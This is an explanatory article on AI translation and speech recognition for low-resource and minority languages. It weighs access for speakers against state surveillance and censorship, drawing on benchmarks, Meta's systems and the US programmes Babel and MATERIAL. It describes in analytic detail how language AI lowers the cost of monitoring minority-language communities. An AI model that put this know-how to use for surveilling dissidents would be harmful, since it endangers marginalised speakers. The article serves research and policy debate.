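# AI for low-resource and minority languages: access for speakers, surveillance by states

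## What are low-resource languages, and why is AI that understands them called dual-use?

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech on which to train artificial intelligence, however many people speak it. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource. In recent years developers have extended translation, speech recognition and other language software to hundreds of them, giving their speakers services that English and French speakers already had. Governments can use the same software, so a police force or censor with no staff who understand a language can still transcribe, translate and search it. Researchers call technology that can be used in both these ways "dual-use", a term familiar from the control of military exports.

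### Low-resource, minority and endangered languages

The terms "low-resource," "minority" and "endangered" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A minority language is the language of a minority of a state's population, as Basque is in Spain. An endangered language is one that parents are ceasing to pass on to their children. A low-resource language is one with little data available, which is only loosely related to whether it is a minority or endangered language.

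*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's project to translate between some 200 languages, classes a language as low-resource if it has fewer than one million sentences of publicly available example translations. Hausa, Javanese and Marathi are low-resource by this definition, although tens of millions of people speak each of them. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, is high-resource, and so are Maltese and Basque. Korean and Tibetan are both minority languages in China, but only Korean is high-resource, presumably because South Korea produces so much text.

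Endangerment is also a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. In the 2026 Stanford white paper *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues cite Irish as an endangered language with substantial digital infrastructure, funded by the state. They prefer the term "digitally disadvantaged" for a language that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications do not support. Mongolian is digitally disadvantaged because the encoding of its script remains incomplete or inconsistent, even though researchers have sizeable collections of text to work with. Welsh, by contrast, has good tools but only modest data.

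*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 research papers, found that a lack of data was the most common test for calling a language low-resource, but that researchers disagreed about which data they meant. Some meant text annotated by hand, and others meant any text online. Still others pointed to a shortage of speakers, linguists, computing power or money. Two languages with similar amounts of data can therefore be in very different situations. About 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak Cherokee, while some 50,000 people speak Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, yet Cherokee has better digital support. Data is still the most useful test for questions of surveillance, because the amount available strongly affects what software can do with a language, whoever is running the software.

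### What the software does

Machine translation converts text, and increasingly speech, from one language into another. Developers train it largely on sentences paired with human translations, which is why Meta's team counted those. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Transcribing one minute of audio by hand can take up to an hour, according to Pava and colleagues. The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said.

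Language identification means automatically deciding which language a text or recording is in. It normally comes first, since a translation system is of little use until it receives material in the right language. The task is circular for small languages, because developers hope to find examples of a language on the web, but a model needs examples before it can recognize the language there.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. A single model can translate, summarise, answer questions and sort documents by subject or opinion, following instructions in ordinary words. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer's oversight. Meta released its No Language Left Behind translation models this way, along with training data and a tool that identifies the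 language of a text.

### Dual use, surveillance and censorship

European Union rules define dual-use goods as those with both civilian and military applications, a definition that fits only some language software. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) offers a definition for language research instead. In a survey completed by 48 researchers and practitioners, a slight majority (56%) agreed with a first draft, but most found it too vague and wanted to know, among other things, what counted as harmful. The final version defines dual use as the "malicious reuse" of code, data, models and other research products whose makers meant no harm. Reuse is malicious when someone uses such a product to harm any group in society, particularly marginalised groups.

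The definition leaves out accidental harm, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes. It also leaves out tools whose main purpose is harmful from the start; the paper's example is software that predicts which offenders will reoffend. So a translation model that a ministry commissions to watch a minority is not dual-use in this sense, but the public datasets and models its engineers borrow are.

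Kaffee and colleagues also limit harm to violence, which they distinguish from "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified. This restriction is harder to apply to governments because, taken literally, it would exclude much of what worries people about states, which generally regard their own monitoring as justified. The survey respondents, who were few and nearly all worked in Europe or North America, nonetheless named surveillance as a possible misuse of machine translation and multilingual research. They named both surveillance and censorship as misuses of information extraction, the automatic retrieval of facts from text. A looser and more workable definition is that dual use is the capacity of one technology to serve both a beneficial purpose and an intentionally harmful one.

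The two harmful purposes at issue are surveillance, which means systematically collecting and examining what people say and write, and censorship, which means blocking, deleting or suppressing it. The two are linked in practice, because a censor has to find a message before deleting it. Surveillance is not harmful in itself. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists the settings that earlier research associates with harm: monitoring without consent, potentially of a whole population; the targeting of political dissent; and automated consequences for the people being monitored. A technology's surveillance uplift is what it enables a state to monitor or censor beyond what the state could do without it.

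Welcome and unwelcome uses often rely on the same technology. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a review of twenty years of research on software for Arabic, warns that systems for detecting harmful content or analysing political debate could equally be used to restrict legitimate expression. A program that finds incitement in a million posts can use the same method to find criticism of the president if someone changes the examples it learns from.

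### How the concern arose

Machine translation began as a way of monitoring foreigners. The linguist Amandalynne Paullada traces this history in *Machine Translation Shifts Power* (The Gradient, 2021). The first American efforts followed a 1949 memorandum by the scientist Warren Weaver, who thought of translation as a kind of codebreaking. Much of the funding came from military and other federal agencies that wanted to follow Russian scientific literature. In the 1990s, American drug enforcement wanted machine translation for Spanish, and intelligence and defence bodies wanted it for Chinese and Korean. All of these are widely spoken languages. For a long time, the worry about smaller languages was that they were being neglected.

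In *Digital Surveillance and Digitally-disadvantaged Language Communities* (2019), Zaugg argued that making a small language easier for computers to process helps both its speakers and anyone who wants to monitor them. Zaugg, a researcher at Columbia University, was herself an advocate of better support for the Ethiopian and Eritrean languages that use the Ethiopic script. Large-scale monitoring of speech and writing, she argued, typically depends on this kind of processing. A standard script, standard spelling and language software all make it easier, and so make a community more "legible" to those watching it. For example, a search for a slogan works when everybody spells it the same way, but misses many uses when people improvise. In her account, the languages with the least support also belong disproportionately to communities at odds with a government or a company, sometimes simply because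 they exist.

In Zaugg's most vivid example, Chinese #MeToo activists sent photographs of handwritten characters turned upside down so that the censors' character-recognition software would fail to read them. The example makes it plausible that software that can read a language helps a state monitor its speakers. But Chinese is one of the best-supported languages in the world, and the example does not show that a new keyboard or translator for a small language has brought anybody to the attention of the police. Zaugg acknowledged that the paper held more questions than answers, including whether military and intelligence research draws on the open datasets that academics and volunteers publish for a community's benefit. She also acknowledged that some minority communities contain violent groups, and that monitoring those groups can save lives.

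*Digitally-disadvantaged languages* (Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy, 2022) describes speakers whom platforms neglect and governments watch. Social media companies do too little to remove hate speech and false news in these languages. When reporters looked into Facebook's fact-checking in Nigeria in 2018, they found four full-time staff, none of whom spoke Hausa. Governments, meanwhile, pay for translation tools in languages of "strategic interest". Zaugg and colleagues also warn that the less text there is in a language, the more likely anyone mining it is to intrude on an identifiable person's privacy. They object to the phrase "low-resource" because it describes a shortage and draws attention away from the political history behind it.

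Neither paper covered cost in much detail. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues had addressed it the year before in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue of 21 risks from a team based largely at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wrote that sifting the material collected by mass surveillance had previously required millions of human analysts. A language model needs only a few examples to become an accurate classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and one category might be political dissent. Finding dissenters would then cost less. People who expect to be watched may also censor themselves, which reduces the state's work.

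The passage concerns language models in general, but it arguably applies more strongly to small languages. A state has plenty of officials who can read its majority language, so a classifier for that language saves wages, whereas a classifier for a language that hardly any official reads gives the state an ability it lacked. Weidinger and colleagues labelled the risk "anticipated" rather than "observed". That label is now out of date, because *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) documents Chinese state backing for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communications.

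No Language Left Behind, Meta's paper on the best-known translation system for small languages, acknowledges this risk in its closing discussion of social impact. A passage on the "Janus-faced" nature of digital participation says that participating more online makes a group more visible, which may "amplify the odds of groups becoming targeted for surveillance and censorship". This mechanism differs slightly from Zaugg's, in which whoever is watching gains the means to process a language, because here the speakers put more of their lives online, where they can be watched. A good translation system plausibly has both effects.

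Costa-jussà and colleagues then suggest better detection of hate speech and phishing, long-term investment in fighting online abuse, and better online literacy. These remedies might protect people from fraud and bigotry, but they seem unlikely to hinder a government. The paper next defends the open release of the models and data. Some speakers also wanted visibility. The team had interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, most of them immigrants in the United States and Europe and about a third of them technology workers. A few said that inclusion in commercial translation services made them feel seen, and one hoped that digital visibility would push institutions at home to take native languages more seriously.

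### Two starting points

Those who put access first start from the harm that exclusion already does. Pava and colleagues count over 6,000 living languages as digitally disadvantaged, and they describe effects ranging from shopping messages that nobody can type to evacuation orders that people cannot read in their own language. The shortage also perpetuates itself, because people without keyboards and fonts for their language write less in it, which leaves too little text to train the next generation of tools. Stanford (2025), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, calls the result "systematic exclusion". Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* argues that market forces have not produced the necessary investment and that the gap widens the longer it lasts. On this view, choosing to leave a language unsupported harms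 people, and those who would delay support must justify doing so.

People who put surveillance first start by asking who holds power over the speakers. Paullada objects to treating technology for low-resource languages as a good in itself, and remarks that speakers have plenty of resources in their idioms, jokes, fables and oral histories. The languages are low-resource only in the sense that data collectors have little material to work with. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) takes up the objection and adds that some communities do not want outside companies to turn their language into a commodity. The worry is greatest where a state already distrusts the speakers. In *The Risks of Language Models in Minority Languages* (2023), a developer considering a language model for Balochi set out the risks first. The governments of Iran and Pakistan, as well as Western intelligence agencies, have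 long monitored Balochi-speaking communities, and most of the dangers the developer listed came from states that wanted more power and better surveillance. The list of benefits was longer, and began with reaching people after natural disasters. The developer did not believe a simple calculation could weigh the risks against the benefits, assumed that well-funded agencies already had their own Balochi tools, and began to assemble a dataset.

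## How well does AI handle these languages now?

AI systems can now transcribe clear, read-aloud speech in more than a thousand languages and translate several hundred languages into English well enough to convey the gist. They are much worse at writing small languages than at reading them, and they still struggle with casual speech. The best general-purpose language models of late 2025 handled Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian moderately well, while many smaller models did little better than chance.

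### Learning from little data

The amount of translated text still largely determines how well a model translates a language. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's latest translation system, found that quality improves noticeably at about 40,000 translated sentences, roughly a Bible plus one other source, and again at a million. The Bible is useful because it exists in over 2,000 languages and translations keep its verse numbers, so a program can match a verse in a small language with the same verse in English without understanding either. But a model trained on scripture learns formal, often archaic language on a narrow range of subjects.

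Developers can work with less than a million sentences partly because of transfer. A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for many languages, so what it learns from one language helps with others, especially related languages that share vocabulary and grammar. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences scored as well as much larger ones, which Alastruey and colleagues attribute to their close resemblance to a high-resource language. Transfer also has drawbacks. *Translation and data ethics* cites research showing that the grammar of larger languages "bleeds" into translations into smaller ones, and describes a model that writes about bacon and eggs when asked for Urdu text about breakfast.

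Another method is to search the web for translations that nobody has labelled as such. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. It then pairs each sentence with its nearest neighbours in English. This "mining" supplied much of the training data for No Language Left Behind, Meta's 2022 system. It added little to the 2026 system, for which it found only about 100,000 sentences in some 60 languages. For N'Ko, a written standard for the Manding languages of West Africa, the mined data raised a translation score from 13.0 to 13.7 out of 100.

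Back-translation helped more. The developer collects ordinary text in the small language, has an existing model translate it roughly into English, and discards the worst results. The new model then learns to turn the machine-made English back into the original text. Most of the errors are in the English, so the model still learns to produce sentences that people wrote. In one experiment the method raised the average score for translating from English into the least-resourced languages from 20.0 to 24.3. For those languages, results were best when synthetic text made up about 10 to 20% of the training mixture, and got worse with too much.

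Back-translation can start from a small set of translations. Meta commissioned translations of 605 short paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, into 109 low-resource languages. A "seed" set of this kind is too small to train a good translator in both directions, but Alastruey and colleagues note that it can support reasonable translation into English, which makes back-translation possible.

Speech recognition faces a similar shortage, since few recordings come with transcripts. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, began with 4.3 million hours of speech and ignored transcripts altogether. Their training program hides stretches of a recording, and the model must pick out the missing fragment from among 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. For each hidden fragment, training reduces the quantity

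−log [ exp(sim(c, q)) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)) ]

where c is the model's prediction, q is the true fragment, q′ runs over the true fragment and the decoys, and sim measures how alike two fragments are. The quantity falls as the prediction comes to resemble the truth more than it resembles the decoys. This is self-supervised learning: the recording itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write anything down.

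The team then used more than 120,000 hours of transcribed speech to teach the model which letters go with which sounds. The researchers also tuned small models on single languages, using only five to ten hours of transcribed speech for each. Nine hours of Central Kurdish reduced the smallest model's share of wrong characters from 15% to 6%, but under eight hours of Eloyi, a Nigerian language, reduced it only from 34% to 32%. A separate version of the system can attempt to transcribe a language that was not in its training data if the user supplies ten recordings with transcripts. On 32 languages deliberately left out of training, this version got 14% of characters wrong, compared with 26% for the best model given no examples.

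### How researchers score the results

BLEU, a long-established measure of machine translation, counts how many of the machine's single words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation of the same text. The formula is BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where pₙ is the share of the machine's n-word runs that match and BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

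A newer measure, chrF++, counts matching runs of characters as well as matching words. A word with the wrong ending counts as a miss under BLEU, but most of its letters still count under chrF++. This suits languages such as Uyghur, which build long words out of many suffixes. Neither measure reliably captures meaning. If a translation drops "not" from "the police did not open fire", both scores stay high. Researchers therefore also use human ratings and models trained to predict those ratings.

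The word error rate of a speech recogniser is easier to interpret. If a speaker says ten words and the transcript has one wrong word, one missing and one extra, the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Keren and colleagues mostly report a character error rate, the same calculation done on letters, which usually gives a lower figure. If mistakes fell at random, a character error rate of 10% would put an error in about 41% of five-letter words. Real mistakes cluster, so fewer words are affected, but a transcript with that error rate still contains many wrong words.

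### From 200 languages to 1,600

In 2022, No Language Left Behind roughly doubled the number of languages that most translation systems covered. To test it, Costa-jussà and colleagues created FLORES-200, a set of sentences that people translated into 204 languages. Because every sentence exists in every language, the team could test translation between any two of them, and it tested more than 40,000 combinations. The model's BLEU scores were 44% better than the previous best system's. Google researchers were exploring translation for a thousand languages that same year, but Alastruey and colleagues judge that their effort did not lead to a lasting system. The large language models that followed mostly improved translation for languages that translation systems already covered.

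Omnilingual MT, which Meta announced in March 2026, covers more than 1,600 languages, but it translates many of them poorly. The table gives chrF++ scores for an eight-billion-parameter version of the system on BOUQuET, a new test in 275 languages.

| Translated sentences available for training | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
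| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

To estimate how many languages Omnilingual MT can usefully translate into English, its developers had people rate translations on a five-point scale and worked out how an automatic score corresponds to their ratings. They then applied that score to Bible translations in 1,560 languages. A rating of 2.5 means roughly that most sentences keep their core meaning. Omnilingual MT reached that level for about 440 languages, compared with 221 for the 2022 model. At a stricter level of 3.5, the total was about 130 for both systems. English readers can therefore get the gist of text in many more languages than four years earlier, but the number that machines translate well has not grown much. Even the figure of 440 is probably too high for everyday text, because the test used scripture and the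 system had learned many of these languages largely from scripture.

AI systems find it harder to write a small language than to read it. When Meta's researchers tested other systems on translation from English, the output was almost random beyond the best 300 to 400 languages. Omnilingual MT stayed above that level for about 1,200, though automatic measures cannot show whether its sentences in those languages are grammatical or natural. Human judges gave its translations from larger into smaller languages an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the strongest rival. Translations from smaller into larger languages, which are all someone needs to understand what other people are saying, averaged 3.3, compared with 2.7.

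Despite these averages, most translations received the lowest possible mark when going from Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script, from Spanish into Tzotzil (a Mayan language of Mexico), or from Purépecha (another Mexican language) into Spanish. Translation between French and Wolof, however, was among those that improved most.

A specialised system also does not need to be large. Meta's specialised model with one billion parameters scored slightly higher on BOUQuET than its general-purpose model Llama 3 with 70 billion.

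Speech recognition has expanded even faster. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, handles 99 languages. Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, handles more than 1,600, including over 500 that no recogniser had supported before. On 81 languages that both systems cover, the average character error rate was 5.6% for Meta's largest model and 22.6% for Whisper. Meta's model had a character error rate of 10% or less in 1,237 of 1,570 languages.

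Training data again explains much of the difference between languages. The error rate was below 10% for 95% of languages with at least ten hours of transcribed training speech, but for only 36% of languages with less.

Results also differ by region. The model reached the 10% mark in 82 of 83 languages of the Amazon basin, 72% of those in the Atlantic–Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and 66% of Afroasiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. Amazonian languages are unlikely to be inherently easier to transcribe. Much of their success is probably due to the recordings, since much of the data for the smallest languages consists of clean recordings of religious texts by a handful of speakers.

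Spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe. Keren and colleagues paid native speakers to record natural speech, often in noisy places. On languages new to the system, the model got 22.6% of characters wrong even after training on such recordings. In 13 languages for which the team already had other data, a model trained only on that older data got 39.5% of characters wrong on the new recordings. Adding natural speech to the training reduced this to 11.5%. A system that does well on audiobook-style speech may therefore be nearly useless on conversation until someone records and transcribes conversations to train it on.

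### Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on three minority languages of China. Its benchmark, CMiLBench, comes from Minzu University of China and contains 24,663 items, divided equally among Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian in its traditional script. Of these items, 57% were machine-translated from existing Chinese tests and then corrected line by line by linguists. Another 32% come from language examinations and from writing on local history, folklore and medicine, and the rest come from earlier datasets in these languages. The team left out Zhuang, the language of China's largest minority, because they could not find enough good text.

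The benchmark has 17 tasks. Six "foundation" tasks cover general skills: sorting texts by subject, answering questions about a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving arithmetic problems and answering general-knowledge questions. Six more cover the languages and cultures, including translation to and from Chinese, and the last five cover safety. Two benchmarks from 2025 were narrower. MiLiC-Eval has about 24,000 items in nine basic language tasks and adds Kazakh, while TLUE covers only Tibetan, with 22,963 items translated from Chinese tests.

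The table shows the foundation score followed by the minority-knowledge score, each out of 100.

| Model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 71 / 67 | 65 / 48 | 68 / 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 66 / 53 | 43 / 32 | 65 / 58 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 60 / 36 | 30 / 16 | 67 / 58 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 52 / 38 | 39 / 28 | 55 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 48 / 40 | 28 / 15 | 48 / 49 |
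| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 44 / 29 | 27 / 16 | 46 / 33 |
| Average of all 14 | 44 / 32 | 32 / 20 | 47 / 39 |

Many of the foundation questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed at random would score roughly 20. The average of 32 in Mongolian is not far above that, and a model that scores 27 can do very little with the language.

A single score also combines skills that have little to do with one another. Qwen3-Max solved only 20% of the arithmetic problems in Tibetan, which lowered its average, but it correctly sorted 76% of Tibetan texts into seven subjects. Gemini sorted at least 84% correctly in all three languages. In Uyghur, Claude and GPT-5.1 did almost as well, at 84% each, but GPT-5.1 sorted only 35% correctly in Mongolian. The models rank differently again on translation. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with a middling overall score, was the best of the 14 at translating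 between Tibetan and Chinese, with a combined BLEU and chrF++ score of 56. Gemini scored 54 and GPT-5.1 scored 20. For a particular use, the score on that task is more informative than the overall score.

Gemini's lead on the knowledge questions deserves some caution because Li and colleagues used a Gemini model to draft questions and answers from the cultural material. They then used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the open-ended answers, including those two models' own. On 450 answers, the automatic marks correlated with human marks at 0.77, and the two graders ranked the competing models identically. These checks make the ranking more credible but do not exclude a shared bias towards answers that resemble the graders' own. The foundation scores do not have this problem because they come from fixed answers and automatic text comparison.

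An earlier comparison found worse results. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026), which first appeared in April 2025, tested ten open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters, six from Chinese developers and four from Western ones. The models had to name the language of texts from news sites and similar sources, and any answer that contained the right name counted as correct. Most models could not identify Uyghur, and all did badly on Kazakh, but most identified at least 75% of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts. The Chinese models were better than the Western ones at Mandarin, but no better at minority languages.

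The two papers rank the languages in almost opposite orders. Uyghur was hard to identify but is the easiest of the three on CMiLBench, while Mongolian was easy to identify and is the hardest. This is probably because few languages use the Tibetan or traditional Mongolian script, so a model can easily identify them by script without understanding them. Uyghur and China's Kazakh use forms of the Arabic script, which many languages share. Wang and colleagues also gave the models reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers, and in Tibetan most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

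The papers used different tests, so their results do not measure progress directly. But both tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the French company Mistral's 7B model, which scored between 24 and 39 on CMiLBench's foundation tasks, near the bottom of the table. The more hopeful results in the later paper therefore come mainly from larger and newer models, not from an easier test. Both papers cover general-purpose models, so neither shows how well a model built specifically for Uyghur or Tibetan would perform.

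### What "safety" means on CMiLBench

The five safety tasks are translations of questions from CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test of language models. They cover discrimination, commercial compliance, the protection of rights, the safety of services and "value alignment". One sample question in Uyghur asks which of several acts is illegal. These categories resemble those in Western work on AI safety, but their content may differ. Wang and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold socialist values as well as avoid discrimination. They also cite users' reports that DeepSeek's R1 model refused to discuss Tibet, Taiwan and Tiananmen. A high score for value alignment may therefore partly reward agreement with official positions, and it does not guarantee that a model will treat Tibetan or Uyghur speakers fairly.

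The safety scores are odd. Mistral's small model hardly beats guessing on the foundation tasks in Uyghur, yet it scored 69 on safety in the same language, ahead of Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba model, came second of the 14 models on safety in Tibetan with 73 but scored 38 in Uyghur. A model that cannot follow the questions cannot judge them, so some of these scores more likely reflect a tendency to choose one kind of answer.

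### What the scores miss

The text in these tests is unlike most of what people write to their friends. FLORES sentences come from Wikipedia and related sites, Meta's widest test uses the Bible, and CMiLBench draws on examinations, reference material and translated questions. In a group chat, people may use dialect, slang and improvised spellings, or switch to Chinese, French or Spanish halfway through a sentence. Alastruey and colleagues observe that the large multilingual collections used for training also over-represent formal and religious text and under-represent dialects and colloquial styles. Accuracy on everyday messages is probably lower than the published figures, though these tests don't measure the difference.

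Speech tests also tend to tell the system which language it is hearing. In an experiment with volunteers' recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice project, one Omnilingual ASR model had a character error rate of 11.8% when it had to identify the language itself and 7.9% when the researchers supplied the language and script. Most of the difference came from transcripts in the wrong language or script. People also misidentify languages. When Keren and colleagues had a second supplier check small samples of their commissioned recordings, they found wrong language labels in 20 of 206 languages, with particular problems among varieties of Arabic and Fula. Background noise did less harm than one might expect, except in the worst recordings.

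Published scores can also be too high because a model was trained on the test questions. FLORES and most other benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the web. Li and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for CMiLBench, particularly with commercial models, whose makers seldom disclose their training data. Their use of newly digitised material reduces the risk for the questions on local knowledge, where models scored 11 to 14 points lower than on knowledge questions translated from Chinese. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but unfamiliar subject matter would also lower scores.

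Current models would probably score higher in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur than those tested on CMiLBench. The newest systems on the benchmark date from late 2025, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released stronger ones since. But general progress does not improve performance equally in every language. GPT-5.1 was within a point of the best model on the foundation tasks in Uyghur but 34 points behind it in Mongolian.

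## What does a state need to monitor a language, and which steps does AI make cheaper?

To monitor what people say or write in a language, a state has to collect the material, recognise the language, turn speech or images into text, translate it, search or sort it, link it to a person, have somebody check the result, and act. Language AI mainly reduces the cost of the middle steps, which used to require people who knew the language and whom the state trusted with secret material. A small language might have only a handful of such people. Collecting messages and sending out police officers cost about as much as before.

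Intelligence agencies rarely publish how well they do any of this, but three American research programmes turned the middle steps into public tasks with published scores. IARPA, the research arm of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, ran Babel (2012–2016), on finding keywords in recorded speech, and MATERIAL (2017–2021), on searching foreign speech and text with English queries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the third, LORELEI, and presented it chiefly as a tool for disaster relief. The scores are for research prototypes, so they show what was possible at the time, not what any agency later used.

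### Collecting messages and recognising the language

To collect material in a language, a state mainly needs access to telephone networks, platforms' records, seized phones or public posts. A better translation model does not help a state get past encryption, but it makes the collected material more valuable. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022), a fact sheet on the programme, describes the growing mass of data in smaller languages as "of little value if the information cannot be effectively searched". Once a state can search such recordings, it has more reason to gather and keep them, and it can also search recordings made before the software existed.

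Before automatic language identification, somebody had to look at each text or listen to each recording and pass it to the right linguist. Software now does this sorting for almost nothing. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, collected over 100 million words in some languages for LORELEI, far too many for people to check. *Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)* (Tracey and Strassel, 2020) explains that staff checked the documents they had chosen for translation or annotation and left the rest to a Google language identifier. Closely related languages and short, informal messages are harder to identify, and a misidentified message goes to the wrong software at every later step.

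### Finding words in speech

*Babel Program*, Harper's briefing for the research teams, describes the problem Babel was meant to solve. An intelligence agency acquires thousands of hours of speech in a language that has become important to it, but few of its analysts understand the language and no speech software exists for it. Babel's software was meant to pick out the passages most worth an analyst's time. The analyst would type a word in the language, get a list of places where it might occur, and listen to them. Babel therefore still needed someone who knew the language, but that person no longer had to listen to everything.

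IARPA gave competing teams 40 to 80 hours of transcribed telephone conversation in each language, and in some rounds tested them on as little as three hours. The plan was for about 2,000 people per language to sign consent forms and then phone a friend, some of them from cars, bars or shopping malls. Gales, Knill and Ragni (2017), in *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting*, count 25 languages, including Pashto, Zulu, Amharic, Guarani and Igbo. Each round ended with a "surprise" language, and teams were to have four weeks to build a system for it in the first round but only one week in the last. Rubino writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that IARPA did not let teams hire experts in the languages because it wanted machine-learning methods that would carry over to new ones.

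The score for each keyword was

1 − (miss rate + 999.9 × false alarm rate)

and a system's overall score was the average over all keywords. The miss rate is the share of real occurrences that the system failed to find. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of seconds of speech, after subtracting the real occurrences. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one with many false alarms scores below 0. The odd-looking weight treats a false alarm as costing a tenth of what a correct hit is worth and assumes that a keyword occurs once in 10,000 seconds, since 0.1 × (10,000 − 1) = 999.9.

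Suppose people say a word 10 times in 10 hours of recordings, and the system finds six of these and raises one false alarm. The miss rate is 0.4. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, and subtracting the 10 real occurrences leaves 35,990, so the false alarm rate is 1 ÷ 35,990. Multiplying this by the weight gives a penalty of about 0.03. The score is about 1 − 0.4 − 0.03 = 0.57.

IARPA's minimum target was only 0.3. The system in the example could raise 10 false alarms instead of one and still pass with a score of 0.32, even though most of the passages it sent to the analyst would be wrong. The test also used words that people said in the recordings. If a word came up only once in 1,000 hours, a system that raised one false alarm every 10 hours would produce 100 false alarms for each real occurrence.

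Systems reached the target despite very poor transcripts. The table shows results from Gales and colleagues, who used one design for all seven languages and the best possible cut-off between hits and rejections.

| Language | Word error rate | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|
| Dholuo (Kenya) | 46% | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 49% | 0.53 |
| Georgian | 49% | 0.60 |
| Guarani | 51% | 0.50 |
| Mongolian | 56% | 0.41 |
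| Javanese | 60% | 0.36 |
| Igbo | 62% | 0.29 |

A transcript with about half its words wrong is hard to read. Searching the recordings works better than reading the transcript because the system keeps its less likely guesses along with its best one. If a stretch of sound could be any of three words, the index holds all three, and a search for any of them finds the passage.

A system can also improve at search without transcribing much better. The Cambridge team had 535,000 words of transcribed Pashto conversation and added 105 million words of Pashto text from the web. The transcription error rate fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%, but the search score for keywords missing from the original transcripts rose from 0.24 to 0.41. Rubino concluded that the Babel teams had proved it possible to build effective keyword search for a new language in a week. That is fair if "effective" means meeting IARPA's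 target, which allowed many misses and false alarms.

### Searching without knowing the language

A shortage of trusted translators was the main limit on monitoring many small languages. A state might have none with a security clearance, or distrust those it could find because they belonged to the community it was watching. With MATERIAL, analysts no longer needed to know the language even to search it. In an example from its fact sheet, an analyst types "air attack" in English and receives Pashto recordings and documents with short English summaries.

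The programme covered Swahili, Tagalog, Somali, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. For each language, IARPA planned to supply about 50 hours of transcribed speech and about 800,000 words of sentences paired with English translations. Teams could add material they found themselves.

Searching a single English translation of each foreign text can miss relevant passages, because the translation may use a different word from the query. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry et al., 2025) describes a University of Southern California system that estimates how likely each English word is to match each foreign sentence. The system combines the output of several translation programs with other evidence, so it can find a passage even when most of the translations don't use the query word.

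The main score resembled Babel's, except that it counted whole documents and gave false alarms a weight of 40. NIST, the US standards agency that scored the tests, set a target of 0.6 for the last phase in its *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021). All three teams in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues passed the target in that phase's three languages, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian, scoring between 0.79 and 0.85 on text and between 0.65 and 0.80 on speech.

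A score of 0.85 means the system found at least 85% of the relevant documents on average, because every miss lowers the score. Even the lowest score, 0.65 for one team on Georgian speech, means the system wrongly returned fewer than 1% of the irrelevant documents. But the test was easier than real monitoring in that all its documents were in the right language. Most queries were also for particular words or phrases, which are easier to find than an attitude or an intention.

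IARPA (2021) announced that the need for human translation was "substantially waning". The scores support the narrower claim that people can find material in a language they do not know, but do not show that a summary conveys what a speaker meant. Rubino, the programme's manager, said in the same announcement that the approach "should soon be" a standard tool for analysts, which suggests that it was not one yet.

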